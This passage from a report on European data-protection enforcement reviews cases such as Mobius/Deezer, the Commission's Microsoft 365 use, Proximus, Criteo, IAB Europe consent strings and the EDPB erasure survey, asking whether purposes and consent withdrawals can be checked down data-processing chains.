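- It kept the data of more than 46 million Deezer users after the end of the contract (Article 28(3)(g)).
- It copied and used the data without Deezer's instructions, to improve its own services (Article 29).
- It kept no record of the processing it carried out for clients (Article 30).

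Mobius argued that three employees had made the copy without the company's knowledge. CNIL still held Mobius responsible, because the copy was in a Mobius environment that also contained other customers' data. Mobius also argued that the copying could count as performance of the contract, since it might generally improve the service Deezer received. CNIL replied that no clause authorised such a use without prior instructions from Deezer. PPC Land adds that it made no difference whether the improved services were meant for Deezer, or that the contract was still running when the employees made the copy.

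The two defences are hard to reconcile, because a company that did not know about a copy can hardly have made it in order to perform a contract. CNIL's sanctions committee noticed this too. According to PPC Land, it remarked that the second argument suggested Mobius may have broken Article 29 deliberately.

Mobius said that its data processing addendum already contained the information required in the missing record. CNIL found that some of it was absent, including the contact details of Deezer's data protection officer, according to Inside Privacy's *French CNIL Imposes €1M GDPR Fine on Israeli Ad Tech Firm*, a post by lawyers at Covington. A proper record helps a processor know what it has to delete when a client leaves. It might not have helped in this case, because employees who copy data without management's knowledge are unlikely to record the copy.

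Mobius, which has no establishment in the EU, disputed CNIL's jurisdiction. But the GDPR applies to foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, and CNIL decided that analysing and grouping Deezer's listeners amounted to monitoring. CNIL could act without the other national authorities because the procedure for coordinating such cases applies only to companies with an EU establishment. It is less clear whether France can collect the fine. Covington's lawyers point out that CNIL did not explain how it would enforce the fine against a company outside the EU.

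The fine comes to about two cents for each user whose data Mobius kept, but roughly 3 to 4% of the company's annual revenue, which PPC Land reports as 30 to 40 million dollars. CNIL treated the slow deletion as an aggravating factor.

The contract was about as clear as such contracts get, which gave CNIL firm grounds for the fine but did not prevent the copying. The copy existed for more than three and a half years before Deezer traced the leak that revealed it. Deezer might never have found out if nobody had posted the data.

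### Microsoft 365 at the European Commission

Mobius broke a clear limit. In the Microsoft case, the contract was so vague that customer and processor disagreed about what it allowed.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, uses Microsoft 365. It is the controller for the personal data involved, which concern tens of thousands of people. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary is its processor, and the parent company in the United States is one of the sub-processors. EU institutions follow Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 instead of the GDPR, whose rules on purposes and processors are nearly the same. In 2020, the EDPS, which supervises these institutions, found infringements in their use of Microsoft products. It opened a new investigation on 12 May 2021, five days after the Commission signed a new licensing agreement, because several of its most significant concerns remained.

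#### Purposes that two parties read differently

In its decision of 8 March 2024, the EDPS (2024) found that the agreement let Microsoft process personal data for two broad purposes: "to provide" its services and for its own "business operations". Providing a service included "ongoing improvement", which included improving "user productivity". The EDPS observed that these terms could cover anything from adding menu shortcuts to analysing how long employees spend in meetings.

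The Commission answered that a contract for a complex service needs some flexibility, and explained how it understood the wording. The EDPS took this explanation as a sign that the contract could have been more specific. The explanation also did not bind Microsoft, because the Commission had given it to a regulator instead of putting it in the contract.

The Commission and Microsoft disagreed about what "troubleshooting" covered. The Commission thought that Microsoft could use Commission data to fix only the services to which the Commission subscribed. Microsoft had written in a letter that the term was "a more general reference, applying to other Online Services as well". The EDPS read the agreement as the Commission did, but concluded that Microsoft read it differently. In December 2023, the two parties limited "ongoing improvement" to services that the Commission used or subscribed to,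 but left the definition of troubleshooting unchanged. The EDPS took the unchanged definition as a further sign that Microsoft still held to its broader reading.

Neither the Commission nor the EDPS could establish exactly which data were involved. Microsoft's services log what users do, but the company did not publish an inventory of these logs, saying this would reveal trade secrets and create a security risk. The Commission could give examples, such as IP and email addresses, but no complete list. The EDPS considered the risk to staff particularly high because the logs could be used to track their activity in extreme detail. When it asked why a non-disclosure agreement would not have protected Microsoft's interests, the Commission had no explanation. The EDPS also found that Microsoft used AI to suggest text to users as they typed, although the agreement did not specify this.

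#### Who was giving the instructions

The agreement listed the documents that made up the Commission's "complete documented instructions". Microsoft told the EDPS that meetings and other communications specified these instructions further, but neither party could show how those exchanges were documented. The EDPS concluded that the Commission had defined its purposes so vaguely that Microsoft was left to determine some of them itself, which made Microsoft a controller for that part of the processing.

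Microsoft objected that it is unreasonable to expect a customer to give a cloud provider detailed instructions on how to run its core business, and that general wording is normal in the market. The objection has some force, since few customers understand a cloud service as well as its provider does. The EDPS accepted that a processor often has more expertise and may even draft the instructions for the customer to approve. But the customer must still determine every purpose and every type of data, and being common does not make general wording lawful.

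The "business operations" were a clearer case of a processor using data for its own purposes. They covered billing and account management, employee pay and partner incentives, internal reporting and business modelling, and financial reporting. Microsoft said it used only aggregated statistics for these purposes and that they identified nobody. The EDPS pointed out that Microsoft kept the underlying personal data, so the statistics did not meet the usual standard for anonymity. It concluded that Microsoft was a controller for all four purposes.

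Other public bodies had found similar problems, so poor negotiation by the Commission was evidently not the full explanation. The EDPS cites a 2019 assessment by the Dutch Ministry of Justice, which quotes Microsoft on its plans to look for new tools to build: "We will use data to the max, within what the law allows us." Germany's data protection authorities concluded in 2022 that Microsoft's standard processing agreement did not sufficiently set out the purposes of processing, and the Greek authority identified similar issues.

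The EDPS also found that the Commission had not carried out the compatibility test and could not have. A controller that never specified its original purpose has nothing to compare a new purpose with. Vague wording therefore gives a processor more freedom in how it uses data and makes it impossible to apply the test that is supposed to limit that freedom.

#### The orders

The EDPS reprimanded the Commission but did not fine it. By 9 December 2024, the Commission had to specify the purposes and types of data, ensure that Microsoft and its sub-processors acted only on documented instructions, and stop data flows to countries without an *adequacy decision*, an official EU finding that a country protects personal data well enough. The EDPS allowed this time partly so that the Commission could keep performing its public tasks, according to the EDPS's *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365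 infringes data protection law*. Heise online's *Microsoft 365* reported that the Commission and Microsoft each sued to annul the decision.

### The closure and its critics

The Commission submitted a compliance report three days before the deadline. Months of meetings followed, and the Commission sent its last clarifications and contract changes on 3 July 2025. Eight days later the head of the EDPS closed the case. The Commission was now "in control of what happens" in its use of the software, wrote Wiewiórowski (2025), in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*. He listed these changes:

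- The Commission had specified the types of data and the purposes, and had taken measures to keep this specification accurate if Microsoft changed how its services work.
- It had given binding, documented instructions to Microsoft, its affiliates and its sub-processors, and had arranged for all its Microsoft 365 services to come under the stricter terms.
- The contract now named the countries to which data could go. Microsoft had finished setting up a system for keeping data within Europe, with some exceptions, and had committed itself to locating more of the staff and data centres involved in the EU.
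- New clauses restricted when Microsoft could disclose data to public authorities, and when it could keep such a disclosure from the Commission.

Wiewiórowski described the measures as "implemented or scheduled", so some were not yet in place. The EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance with data protection* (2025) adds that the closure does not confirm compliance with any rules the investigation did not cover. The Commission has made the improved terms available to other EU institutions that use the same agreement.

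The privacy expert Andreea Lisievici Nevin called the closure "a pragmatic regulatory move, not a structural fix", according to PPC Land. She objects that the US Cloud Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever the data are stored, and that no contract can override a law. A month before the closure, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, told a French Senate hearing that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French authorization. This limits what the new disclosure clauses can achieve, but it has little bearing on whether Microsoft uses the Commission's data to improve its products.

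PPC Land, which is much harsher than Nevin, calls the outcome "regulatory theater" and asks why the lawsuits continued if the problems were solved. The lawsuits are weak evidence that problems remained, because a party can obey an order while disputing it in court. PPC Land's point about ordinary companies, which cannot negotiate as the Commission did, is more important. Microsoft added several of the Commission's terms to its public contract in February 2025, but reserved the strictest ones, including purposes tied to specific public tasks, for EU institutions.

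Part of the settlement may also not last, because transfers to the United States rely on an adequacy decision that is being challenged at the Court of Justice. In June 2026 Microsoft announced that the court had allowed it to intervene to defend the decision, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Microsoft verdedigt dataverkeer EU-VS*. If the court annuls the decision, the Commission will need another legal basis for those transfers.

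### Whether anyone can check a purpose

One conclusion from these cases is that nobody further up the chain can check compliance with a purpose written in prose. A log can show which account copied a file and when, but not why, and the same copy might be a backup, a test or the start of a new product. Deezer's contract had a plain prohibition, but Deezer did not know that Mobius was breaking it. The Commission's was vague, and only a regulator's questions revealed how differently Microsoft understood it. The advertising company Criteo, which was a joint controller with its partners rather than a processor, kept using people's identifiers after they had asked for erasure. On this view, a stated purpose is useful mainly for assigning blame once something else has exposed the misuse.

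The Microsoft case supports a more hopeful conclusion. A large customer, technical limits and a persistent supervisor together changed how Microsoft handles a client's data. The company had called detailed instructions unreasonable but eventually accepted instructions that the EDPS considered sufficient.

However, the effort was exceptional, as it took more than four years on top of the earlier investigation, and the customer was the EU's own executive. It is also uncertain how much the technical limits helped restrict the purposes for which data was used. In his letter, Wiewiórowski discusses the technical changes under international transfers, and in the section on purposes he credits contractual and organisational measures. The EDPS's press release mentions technical measures in connection with purposes but does not describe any. Wiewiórowski based his conclusions on documents from the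 Commission, and his letter mentions no inspection of Microsoft's systems. The case is therefore good evidence that a powerful customer can get purposes specified and passed down the chain, but much weaker evidence that the processor then keeps to them.

A controller can translate part of a purpose into rules that an auditor or a program can check, so the pessimistic conclusion goes too far, although it is closer to the evidence. Rules to keep no client data outside the live system and to delete everything by 1 December 2020 would have covered the Deezer data. An auditor with access to all of Mobius's systems could have found the copy under either rule without asking why anyone had made it. The Danish authority's "serious criticism" of municipalities over school laptops also supports this approach, because it depended on what a customer can establish before it buys. A customer has more leverage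 if it asks for checkable rules before signing.

Access permissions cannot prevent some uses beyond the agreed purpose. An engineer reading the Commission's logs to repair Teams may open the same files with the same permissions as one reading them to plan a new product. Access tokens have the same weakness because their scope does not include purposes. The only dependable way to limit the use of such data is to send less of it.

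If the hotel turns the traveller's condition, "for this booking only", into an instruction to delete the note at check-out, someone can verify that the software deleted it. It is harder to verify that no employee of the hotel or its supplier used the note for something else before then. The traveller also lacks the Commission's bargaining power, so the company that runs the assistant would have to attach the deletion date before the note leaves its system, and get the travel agency and the hotel to accept it.

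## Rulings on proving and withdrawing consent

Most European rulings on proving and withdrawing consent concern joint or independent controllers. Unlike processors, controllers must be able to prove any consent they rely on and must act on withdrawals themselves.

### A directory entry that came back

The Belgian telephone company Proximus publishes directories that also list other operators' subscribers. The operators send it names, addresses and numbers, and Proximus passes them on to another directory publisher. Each company is an independent controller. Every record has a code, NNNNN if the details may appear in a directory and XXXXX if they must stay confidential. One customer of the operator Telenet did not want to appear, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Proximus NV v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2022) sets out what happened:

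- On 13 January 2019, he asked Proximus to leave him out of its own directories and those of other publishers. Proximus changed his status in its database.
- On 31 January, Telenet sent Proximus a routine update with new details for him, not marked as confidential. Proximus's system processed the file automatically and put him back in the directories.
- On 14 August, he noticed that his number was public and asked again. Proximus removed the entry, asked Google to delete the links to it, and told him that other publishers had learned of his request through its monthly updates. He complained to the Belgian data protection authority.
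- On 5 September, Proximus told him that it had no knowledge of the other publishers' internal procedures.
- On 30 July 2020, the authority fined Proximus 20,000 euros and ordered it to give effect to the withdrawal.

Proximus acted on the first request, but the withdrawal failed because it changed only Proximus's copy of the record, and the updates came from Telenet's. Giving priority to the newest file would not have helped, since Telenet's file was newer than the withdrawal. Proximus could have kept a separate list of people who had opted out and checked every update against it.

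The note about diabetes could return in the same way. If the hotel deletes it but the assistant keeps it in the user's profile, the next booking update may write it back. Revoking the assistant's access token would prevent that update.

#### One consent, one withdrawal

Proximus appealed to a Brussels court, which referred four questions to the Court of Justice. Proximus argued that subscribers had only a right to opt out, so there was no consent to withdraw. The Court disagreed because the ePrivacy Directive, the EU's separate law on electronic communications, requires a publisher to have the subscriber's consent, and this consent has to meet the GDPR's standard.

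The consent is tied to the purpose of publication in a directory, not to a particular publisher. A properly informed person who consents once therefore allows other publishers to list them for the same purpose, even without knowing who those publishers are.

The Court reasoned that if several controllers can rely on a single consent, the person must be able to withdraw it by contacting any one of them. Otherwise the person might have to contact each controller separately, which would make withdrawing consent harder than giving it, contrary to Article 7(3). After withdrawal, none of the controllers can lawfully publish the person's details on the basis of that consent.

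The controller that receives the withdrawal must therefore tell the others. The Court based this duty on the general obligation to ensure and demonstrate lawful processing, in Articles 5(2) and 24, read together with Article 19. Proximus had to inform Telenet, which had supplied the data, and the publishers to which Proximus had sent the data. Each company informed must then inform the controllers to which it passed the data. The duty to inform the supplier goes beyond the wording of Article 19, which mentions only recipients. That duty mattered most in this case because Telenet's update had undone the withdrawal.

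Proximus also argued that the subscriber had only asked for a correction. The Court replied that he wanted accurate data removed, which is a request for erasure even if the company carries it out by changing a code. A publisher that has made data public must also take reasonable steps to inform search engines, taking into account the available technology and the cost. Google handled at least 90% of searches in Belgium, so there were few companies to contact.

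#### How far the ruling reaches

The rule applies when several controllers rely on the same consent for the same purpose. It would cover the travel agency and the hotel if both relied on the user's permission to mention diabetes so that the hotel could provide a refrigerator. If the hotel asked for its own consent at check-in, a withdrawal sent to the agency might not affect that consent. The hotel could also keep the note if it had another legal ground.

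In the judgment's reasoning, the Court writes that a controller "is in fact required" to pass on a withdrawal, but its formal answer is only that a supervisory authority "may require" suitable measures. The formal answer is probably weaker because the Brussels court had asked whether the GDPR prevented the authority from requiring such measures. A company that waited for an order before passing on a withdrawal would be ignoring the Court's reasoning.

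The Court set no deadline or format for passing on a withdrawal and did not require recipients to confirm that they had acted. It also did not rule on whether monthly updates are frequent enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-129/21* (2022) states that deciding the dispute between Proximus and the authority is a matter for the national court.

### Criteo and its partners' promises

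Criteo, a French advertising company, tracks what people look at online and shows them advertisements for similar products on other sites. When someone visits a partner's website, Criteo stores a cookie with a unique identifier on their device so it can recognise them on other partner sites. Criteo had more than 40,000 partner sites, according to the *Q&A* by the campaign group Privacy International. Privacy International and noyb complained about Criteo to CNIL in 2018.

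CNIL fined Criteo 40 million euros in June 2023. Criteo appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which upheld the fine in March 2026, according to PPC Land (2026).

#### No proof and no audits

Criteo had no direct contact with visitors and relied on its partners to ask for consent. Its contracts required them to do so and gave Criteo the right to audit them, according to Bristows' *CNIL fines Criteo €40m for adtech breaches* (2023). But Criteo had never ended a contract over consent. Otto Schmidt's *Personalised advertising* (2023), a reprint of CNIL's press release, adds that Criteo had not audited its partners before the procedure began and no clause required them to give it proof of consent. McDonald's Polska also had not used its audit rights, although its chain was made up of processors.

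CNIL examined 12 of Criteo's partner sites and found that more than half did not obtain valid consent. According to Bird & Bird's *CNIL fines adtech company Criteo €40 million*, CNIL inferred that Criteo was processing a large volume of data without valid consent. The findings are enough to show that Criteo could not rely on the contracts as evidence of consent, but 12 sites out of more than 40,000 are too few to estimate how common the problem was, especially if CNIL did not choose them at random.

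Criteo argued that its partners were joint controllers and should be mainly responsible for consent, because they were in a better position to obtain it. CNIL instead divided responsibility by activity, as the EDPB's *Summary Final Decision Art 60* (2023) explains. The partners were responsible for storing and reading the cookie, and Criteo for what it then did with the data. Article 7(1) therefore required Criteo itself to be able to demonstrate consent, even though its partners had a contractual duty to collect it. The Conseil d'État agreed.

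Criteo improved its checks during the investigation. It began auditing partners in 2020 and dropped one that did not comply. From October 2022, it also assessed publishers' consent practices before signing contracts with them. A new clause requires partners to supply proof of consent promptly on request.

CNIL accepted that Criteo now complied with Article 7(1) but, as Bird & Bird notes, did not explain how Criteo should verify the consent its partners collect. Privacy International considers the clause and the audit plan "quite a low bar". The criticism of the clause is fair, because a partner with a misleading cookie banner can still produce a record that the visitor agreed. An audit is more useful if the auditor visits the partner's site and tries to refuse consent.

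#### What happened after a withdrawal

When people withdrew consent or asked for erasure, Criteo stopped showing them personalised advertisements, so the withdrawal would have seemed to them to work. But Criteo kept their identifiers and the linked browsing records, and continued to use the data to improve its targeting algorithms.

According to Privacy International, Criteo claimed another of the GDPR's legal grounds, a "legitimate interest" in improving its services. CNIL rejected this because Criteo could not be sure that the person had ever validly consented. In PPC Land's account, the Conseil d'État went further and held that a company may not keep and reuse data collected on the basis of consent after the person withdraws that consent. The court's reasoning would apply even to a company with good consent records, which CNIL's argument would not cover.

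PPC Land also reports that the court thought Criteo could have deleted the data. By the time of the fine, Criteo had added a button to its privacy policy for withdrawing consent. To get their data erased, people still had to email its data protection officer, and Criteo then decided whether it had another legal ground to keep it.

The lawyer Peter Craddock criticised the size of the fine. The Conseil d'État had found that "at least some" of the people behind Criteo's identifiers were identifiable, yet it upheld the full amount partly because there were 370 million identifiers. Craddock suggested that regulators test a random sample of identifiers. This would not change the findings about consent, but sampling Criteo's partner sites in the same way could show what share of them obtained consent properly.

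### What a consent string records

Many websites and advertising companies pass on visitors' choices in a standard format, the consent string. IAB Europe, a trade association for digital advertising, sets the rules for it in its Transparency and Consent Framework. On a news site, for example, it works like this:

1. The site uses a *consent management platform*, usually software from an outside company, to show a cookie banner and register the visitor's choices.
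2. The platform encodes the choices as a string of characters and stores it on the visitor's device, often in a cookie.
3. Advertising companies with code on the page read the string. The site's advertising partners also attach it to *bid requests*, the messages that offer the advertising space to buyers in an automated auction.
4. Each company checks the string for its own number and the purposes it wants to pursue, and may forward the string to the next company.

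The string contains a yes or no for each purpose on a fixed list, such as measuring ad performance, and for individual advertising companies. It also contains the identity of the platform that wrote it, a date and the language of the banner. It does not include an image of the banner or any evidence of the click. The format has no place for a condition such as "for this booking only", because a user cannot add a purpose to the list.

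A company that receives a string therefore learns what the platform recorded, which may differ from what the visitor chose. If the banner hid the button for refusing, or the platform recorded a yes before the visitor clicked anything, the string looks the same as one based on valid consent. The string also has no digital signature, so the recipient cannot check whether another company altered or invented it. The website chooses the platform and usually earns more from visitors who agree, so it has a reason to tolerate such errors.

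When a visitor withdraws consent, the platform writes a new string on the device, and companies can read it the next time they have contact with that device. A company that already received the visitor's data but has no further contact with the device gets no message. Under the Proximus ruling, such a company should hear of the withdrawal if it relies on the same consent for the same purpose, but the string alone cannot ensure this.

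### The rulings on IAB Europe

In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority fined IAB Europe 250,000 euros and ordered it to bring the framework into line with the GDPR. IAB Europe argued that it had only written a standard and was not a controller. The authority decided that IAB Europe was a controller for the recording of people's choices in consent strings and lacked a valid legal ground for this. It also found that IAB Europe had not done enough to ensure that the consent signals were valid and intact.

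IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court, a division of the Brussels Court of Appeal, which referred questions to the Court of Justice. On 7 March 2024, the Court of Justice held in *IAB Europe* (C-604/22) that a consent string is personal data if someone can, by reasonable means, link it to an identifier such as the IP address of the visitor's device. This applied even though IAB Europe could not make the link without outside help, because its members had to give it the necessary information on request.

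The Court also held that IAB Europe could be a joint controller for the strings. Its framework set out how platforms had to collect and store people's choices, and IAB Europe could suspend members that broke the rules. But this did not automatically make it responsible for what websites and advertising companies later did with the data.

On 14 May 2025, the Market Court annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds but still found that IAB Europe had violated the GDPR as a joint controller for the strings, and it kept the fine. It rejected the authority's view that IAB Europe was also a controller for the advertising auctions.

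In the Belgian case, the Market Court ruled on IAB Europe's responsibility and did not examine each website's banner. Privacy International's statement that the decision "invalidated the consent mechanism used by thousands of websites" is therefore too broad a description of the final result. Still, an organisation that writes binding rules for recording consent can be responsible for the records, even if it never sees them. An organisation that sets and enforces similar rules for AI agents might face the same argument.

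### Trackers that ignored a refusal

An outsider can more easily check whether a website respects a refusal than what a company does with data on its own servers. An inspector can refuse all cookies and then record what the browser or app sends. CNIL has carried out many such checks.

CNIL sanctioned 21 organisations in 2025 for breaking the rules on cookies and other trackers, according to its *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026). Some had placed trackers without consent, some had informed people badly, and some had failed to respect a refusal or withdrawal. CNIL also ordered several other websites to comply, including some that had not taken withdrawals into account. It does not break down the 21 sanctions by violation, and measuring how often companies ignore a withdrawal would require data from many sites.

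CNIL fined Google 325 million euros and SHEIN 150 million, which together made up almost 98% of the roughly 487 million euros in fines it imposed that year for violations of all kinds. Google's fine also covered advertisements in Gmail. CNIL found that SHEIN's website kept placing new cookies and reading existing ones after visitors had clicked "refuse all" or withdrawn their consent.

#### Fnac's app

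In a more recent case, an app sent data to another company despite a refusal. In October 2026, CNIL fined two companies in the French retail group Fnac Darty a total of 7 million euros. It had inspected their shopping app in March 2024, after a complaint from noyb. According to CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application*, the app sent requests to a third party's domain while people used it. The requests contained an identifier Fnac had assigned to the user and information on what they did in the app, such as the products they viewed.

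Fnac used the data to recommend products and to train its recommendation algorithm. French law allows trackers without consent if they are strictly necessary for a service the user has expressly requested, but CNIL decided that recommendations did not qualify. Rijo (2026) reports in *CNIL fines Fnac €7m after its app tracked users who refused consent* that about 37,400 people used the app each day, and that it kept sending data from users who had refused consent.

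Fnac had introduced a new tool by the time of the fine. CNIL gave the company one month to show that the tool obtains consent where necessary, with a penalty of 10,000 euros for each day of delay. CNIL's notice does not mention an order to delete the data already collected or retrain the algorithm, so the decision may protect people who refuse consent in future without undoing the earlier use of data. The notice also does not specify whether the third party was Fnac's processor or an independent recipient.

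#### Reading without using

In October 2026, the Conseil d'État ruled that a company breaks the rules by reading a cookie after a user withdraws consent, even if it does nothing with the data, according to Musset (2026), in *Publicités et cookies*. The ruling upheld a 50 million euro fine that CNIL had imposed on the telephone company Orange in 2024. CNIL had fined Orange partly because websites could still read cookies after users had withdrawn consent, and partly for advertisements that looked like emails in users' inboxes.

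This makes the rule much easier to enforce, because an inspector can observe the reading itself.

### A US order to check suppliers

The United States has no general federal law that requires consent for processing personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can instead treat some uses of data without consent as unfair business practices. In December 2024, it announced a settlement with the data broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which sold location data from mobile phones to businesses and government agencies. The FTC finalized the order in January 2025.

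Gravy Analytics obtained the data from other companies and so, like Criteo, relied on them to obtain consent. The FTC alleged that the company failed to verify this consent and kept using location data after learning that people had not given informed consent. The case settled, so no court ruled on these allegations.

The order requires a *supplier assessment programme*. The companies must check whether people have consented to the collection and use of their location data, keep records of their suppliers' responses, and stop using data for which there is no consent. They must also delete their older location data, and products developed from them, unless they obtain consent or ensure that the data no longer identify people or reveal sensitive locations.

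CNIL fined Criteo for its past conduct but did not prescribe a method for checking partners. The FTC imposed no fine on Gravy Analytics but made regular checks a legal duty, with possible civil penalties if the company breaks the order. The FTC's order is clearer about what the company must do in future, but its effect still depends on the quality of the checks, because a broker that only collects its suppliers' answers may have complete records and still not know whether anyone consented.

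The hotel in Lisbon would be in a similar position, because it does not see the conversation in which the user gave permission to mention their diabetes. It could ask the travel agency for the exact question and answer, with the date, and refuse the note about diabetes without them. To find out whether the assistant records answers correctly, someone would have to test it, including by refusing permission.

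## Surveys of organisations and measurements of websites

Most fines follow a complaint or a security incident. In surveys and measurements, an authority sends the same questions to a range of hospitals, retailers or town councils, or researchers visit a list of the most popular websites. These studies also cover organisations that nobody has complained about, so they can give some idea of how common a failure is.

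Surveys and measurements are especially useful for studying erasure and withdrawal of consent, because people rarely find out what happened to their data further down a chain. Even when people complain, the case may not appear in the record of fines. Ireland's supervisory authority settled most of its erasure complaints amicably, according to the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), and authorities may close a case without any corrective measure if the controller deletes the data during the investigation.

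### The EDPB's survey on erasure

The EDPB's coordinated actions are joint projects in which national authorities examine the same topic at the same time. The fourth, in 2025, was on the right to erasure, which covers erasure after a withdrawal of consent as well as on other grounds. Of the 32 authorities that took part, nine opened or continued formal investigations and 23 began by gathering facts. The authorities worked from a common questionnaire, which each could shorten or adapt.

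The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers and received answers from 764, of which 431 were public bodies. Four of the five authorities that wrote to the most controllers each received answers from between 0.6% and 14% of them, while other fact-finding authorities received answers from at least 60%. Every controller answered in the formal investigations.

The likely reasons the EDPB lists for why some controllers did not answer the survey include fear of an investigation and the lack of any procedure for handling or documenting erasure requests. If those reasons were common, the controllers that answered are probably better organised than the ones that didn't, and the survey makes compliance look better than it is.

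Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average", and a few rated it as high. Seventeen raised concerns about controllers whose internal procedures for erasure requests were missing, incomplete or rarely reviewed. Half raised concerns about backups. Some controllers treated closing a customer's account as erasure but kept the data in their internal systems. Others tried to anonymise data instead of deleting it, but only masked part of it or swapped names for codes, which does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion.

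Most of the controllers had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. This helps explain the missing procedures. It also means that many answers describe what a controller believes it would do rather than what it has done. In Bulgaria, almost 43% of respondents skipped the questions about specific situations because they had never had a request.

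#### What controllers said about recipients and processors

The questionnaire asked what steps controllers take to inform other controllers and recipients about an erasure. The EDPB gives no figure for how many take such steps or how many instruct their processors to delete. Neither subject is among the seven recurring problems it identifies. That could mean most controllers do both, but a questionnaire is unlikely to detect notices that never arrived.

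The EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF Right to erasure* (2026) contain more on this, though still few numbers. The Czech respondents, all private companies, said they inform every recipient when they erase data, as Article 19 requires. Only some also tell the data subject who those recipients are.

The first of these answers is hard to rely on, because a controller can sincerely say that it informs every recipient while not knowing about some of them. The Danish audit found public bodies in that position. The Czech authority also doubted the consistency of other answers in its survey. For instance, most respondents said they deleted data from backups, but some of them meant only that a newer backup would eventually overwrite the old one.

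The German report, which combines the findings of seven authorities on 60 controllers, gives a better idea of the practical difficulties:

- Controllers often struggle to find every place where they store a person's data. Several departments, the processors and any joint controllers then have to coordinate the deletion.
- Companies in the same corporate group may keep customers' contact details in a shared database. When one company receives an erasure request, someone has to check whether any of the others still needs the data.
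- Some controllers never delete personal data from backups, and have no process to stop deleted data from returning when they restore one.

A restored backup could therefore undo an erasure, much as Telenet's update undid the withdrawal at Proximus. Controllers can guard against this by keeping a record of deletions and repeating them after each restoration.

The German authorities list two tools among the good practices they found: a direct software connection to the processor that automates erasure, and templates for notifying recipients. The Lisbon hotel could use such a connection to send its software supplier a deletion instruction as soon as the guest withdraws consent. The report does not say how many of the 60 controllers had one. Czech controllers reported problems with deleting data in large cloud systems, where they depend on the provider's tools.

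#### A new legal ground after withdrawal

The Danish authority had opened a formal investigation of six online casinos. Some of them said that if a customer withdrew consent, they would look for a new legal basis instead of deleting the data. The authority thought they were confused about what a legal basis is and had trouble identifying the correct one before they started processing.

Six companies in one sector are too few to show how common this practice is. Their answer is still more credible than the Czech one, because a company under investigation has little reason to invent a practice that makes it look bad. The practice also resembles Criteo's claim of a legitimate interest after users withdrew consent. In Bulgaria, almost all the controllers that had received erasure requests relied on legitimate interest to refuse them or to continue processing. Some of those refusals may have been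 lawful, since the requests did not necessarily involve consent.

German authorities found that some controllers misunderstood the word "withdraw" and used it for data they processed under a contract, where there is no consent to withdraw. A recipient with the same confusion could mishandle even a clear notice of withdrawal.

#### The earlier action on cloud services

The EDPB's first coordinated action dealt more directly with processor chains, since it examined public bodies' use of cloud services. The EDPB published the results in 2023, and they are now mainly of historical interest. The action left open how far a controller's duties extend down the chain of sub-processors, which Opinion 22/2024 later clarified. The 2025 survey came after that opinion but covered erasure, so it did not measure how many controllers now have the list of sub-processors that the opinion calls for.

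### What happens on a website after withdrawal

Researchers can avoid relying on what organisations say about themselves by using a *crawler*, a program that visits websites and records what they store on the device and what the browser sends and receives. Many studies had checked whether websites respect a visitor's initial refusal of consent. *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (Kancherla, Santos and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when a visitor accepts and then withdraws consent.

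This study mainly covers websites and their advertising and analytics partners. Most such partners are controllers in their own right, as in the Criteo case, so the results do not describe processor chains.

#### The samples and the crawl

The team collected its data from within the EU between March and June 2024. It used two overlapping groups of websites:

- **Popular sites.** The researchers took the 200 highest-ranked domains on Tranco, a ranking designed for research, and could reach 158 of them. They used these sites to study how a visitor withdraws consent and what happens to cookies.
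- **Sites with a recognisable consent system.** These were 281 sites that used IAB Europe's Transparency and Consent Framework or OneTrust, the most popular consent management platform. Of these, 56 came from the first group and 225 from a random selection of 1,000 sites ranked between 200 and 5,000. The researchers used them to study consent records and what third parties learned.

A *third party* here is any company other than the website itself whose code runs on the page or whose servers the page contacts.

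The crawler recorded each site's behaviour at four stages:

1. On arrival, with an empty browser.
2. After accepting all cookies.
3. After withdrawing that consent.
4. After clearing the browser, returning and refusing consent from the start.

The recording was automatic, but a person had to find where to withdraw consent, because different sites put the option in very different places and call it very different things.

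The researchers observed third parties in two ways. Consent platforms offer a function that other companies' scripts can call to read the visitor's choice, and the team replaced it with a version that also logged who called it. They also searched the web traffic for consent strings, including in web addresses and in data sent to servers. A third party that receives a "yes" after the visitor accepts should receive a "no" after the visitor withdraws. If the crawler recorded the first message but not the second, the researchers counted that company as not informed.

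#### How hard it was to withdraw

About half of the popular sites let visitors reach the option to withdraw consent in one step or none, usually through a link at the bottom of the page. About a fifth put it in a privacy or cookie policy, at least two steps away. Another fifth sent visitors elsewhere, such as to their browser settings or an outside opt-out page, and a few told them to send an email. Nine sites offered no way to withdraw, although only four of those stored advertising or analytics cookies. These shares are approximate because the paper's counts by interface type add up to 161 sites instead of 158.

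On 43 of the 56 sites with a recognisable consent platform (77%), a visitor could find the option to withdraw consent in at most one step, compared with about 30% of the other sites. Standard software evidently helps with the part of withdrawal that visitors can see.

#### What was left after withdrawal

The table lists the main results for what happened next. The denominators differ because each check was possible only on some sites.

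| Finding after the visitor withdrew | Sites |
|---|---|
| Advertising or analytics cookies were still on the device | 69 of 120 (57.5%) |
| A consent string still recorded a "yes" | 22 of 136 (16%) |
| OneTrust's own record still contained a "yes" | 22 of 152 (14%) |
| At least one third party had read the "yes" through the platform's function but did not read the "no" | 23 of 238 (10%) |
| At least one third party had received the "yes" in a web request but not the "no" | 101 of 136 (74%) |

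Most sites had the same number of advertising and analytics cookies after users withdrew consent as after they accepted. There were usually more than after users refused. Someone who accepts and then changes their mind is therefore worse off than someone who refused at the start, although the law lets people withdraw consent at any time.

A leftover cookie does not prove that anyone used it. But under the Orange ruling merely reading it is a breach, and browsers often send an existing cookie automatically when they contact the company that set it. The researchers used a program to identify advertising and analytics cookies, so their count may wrongly include some that a site considers necessary.

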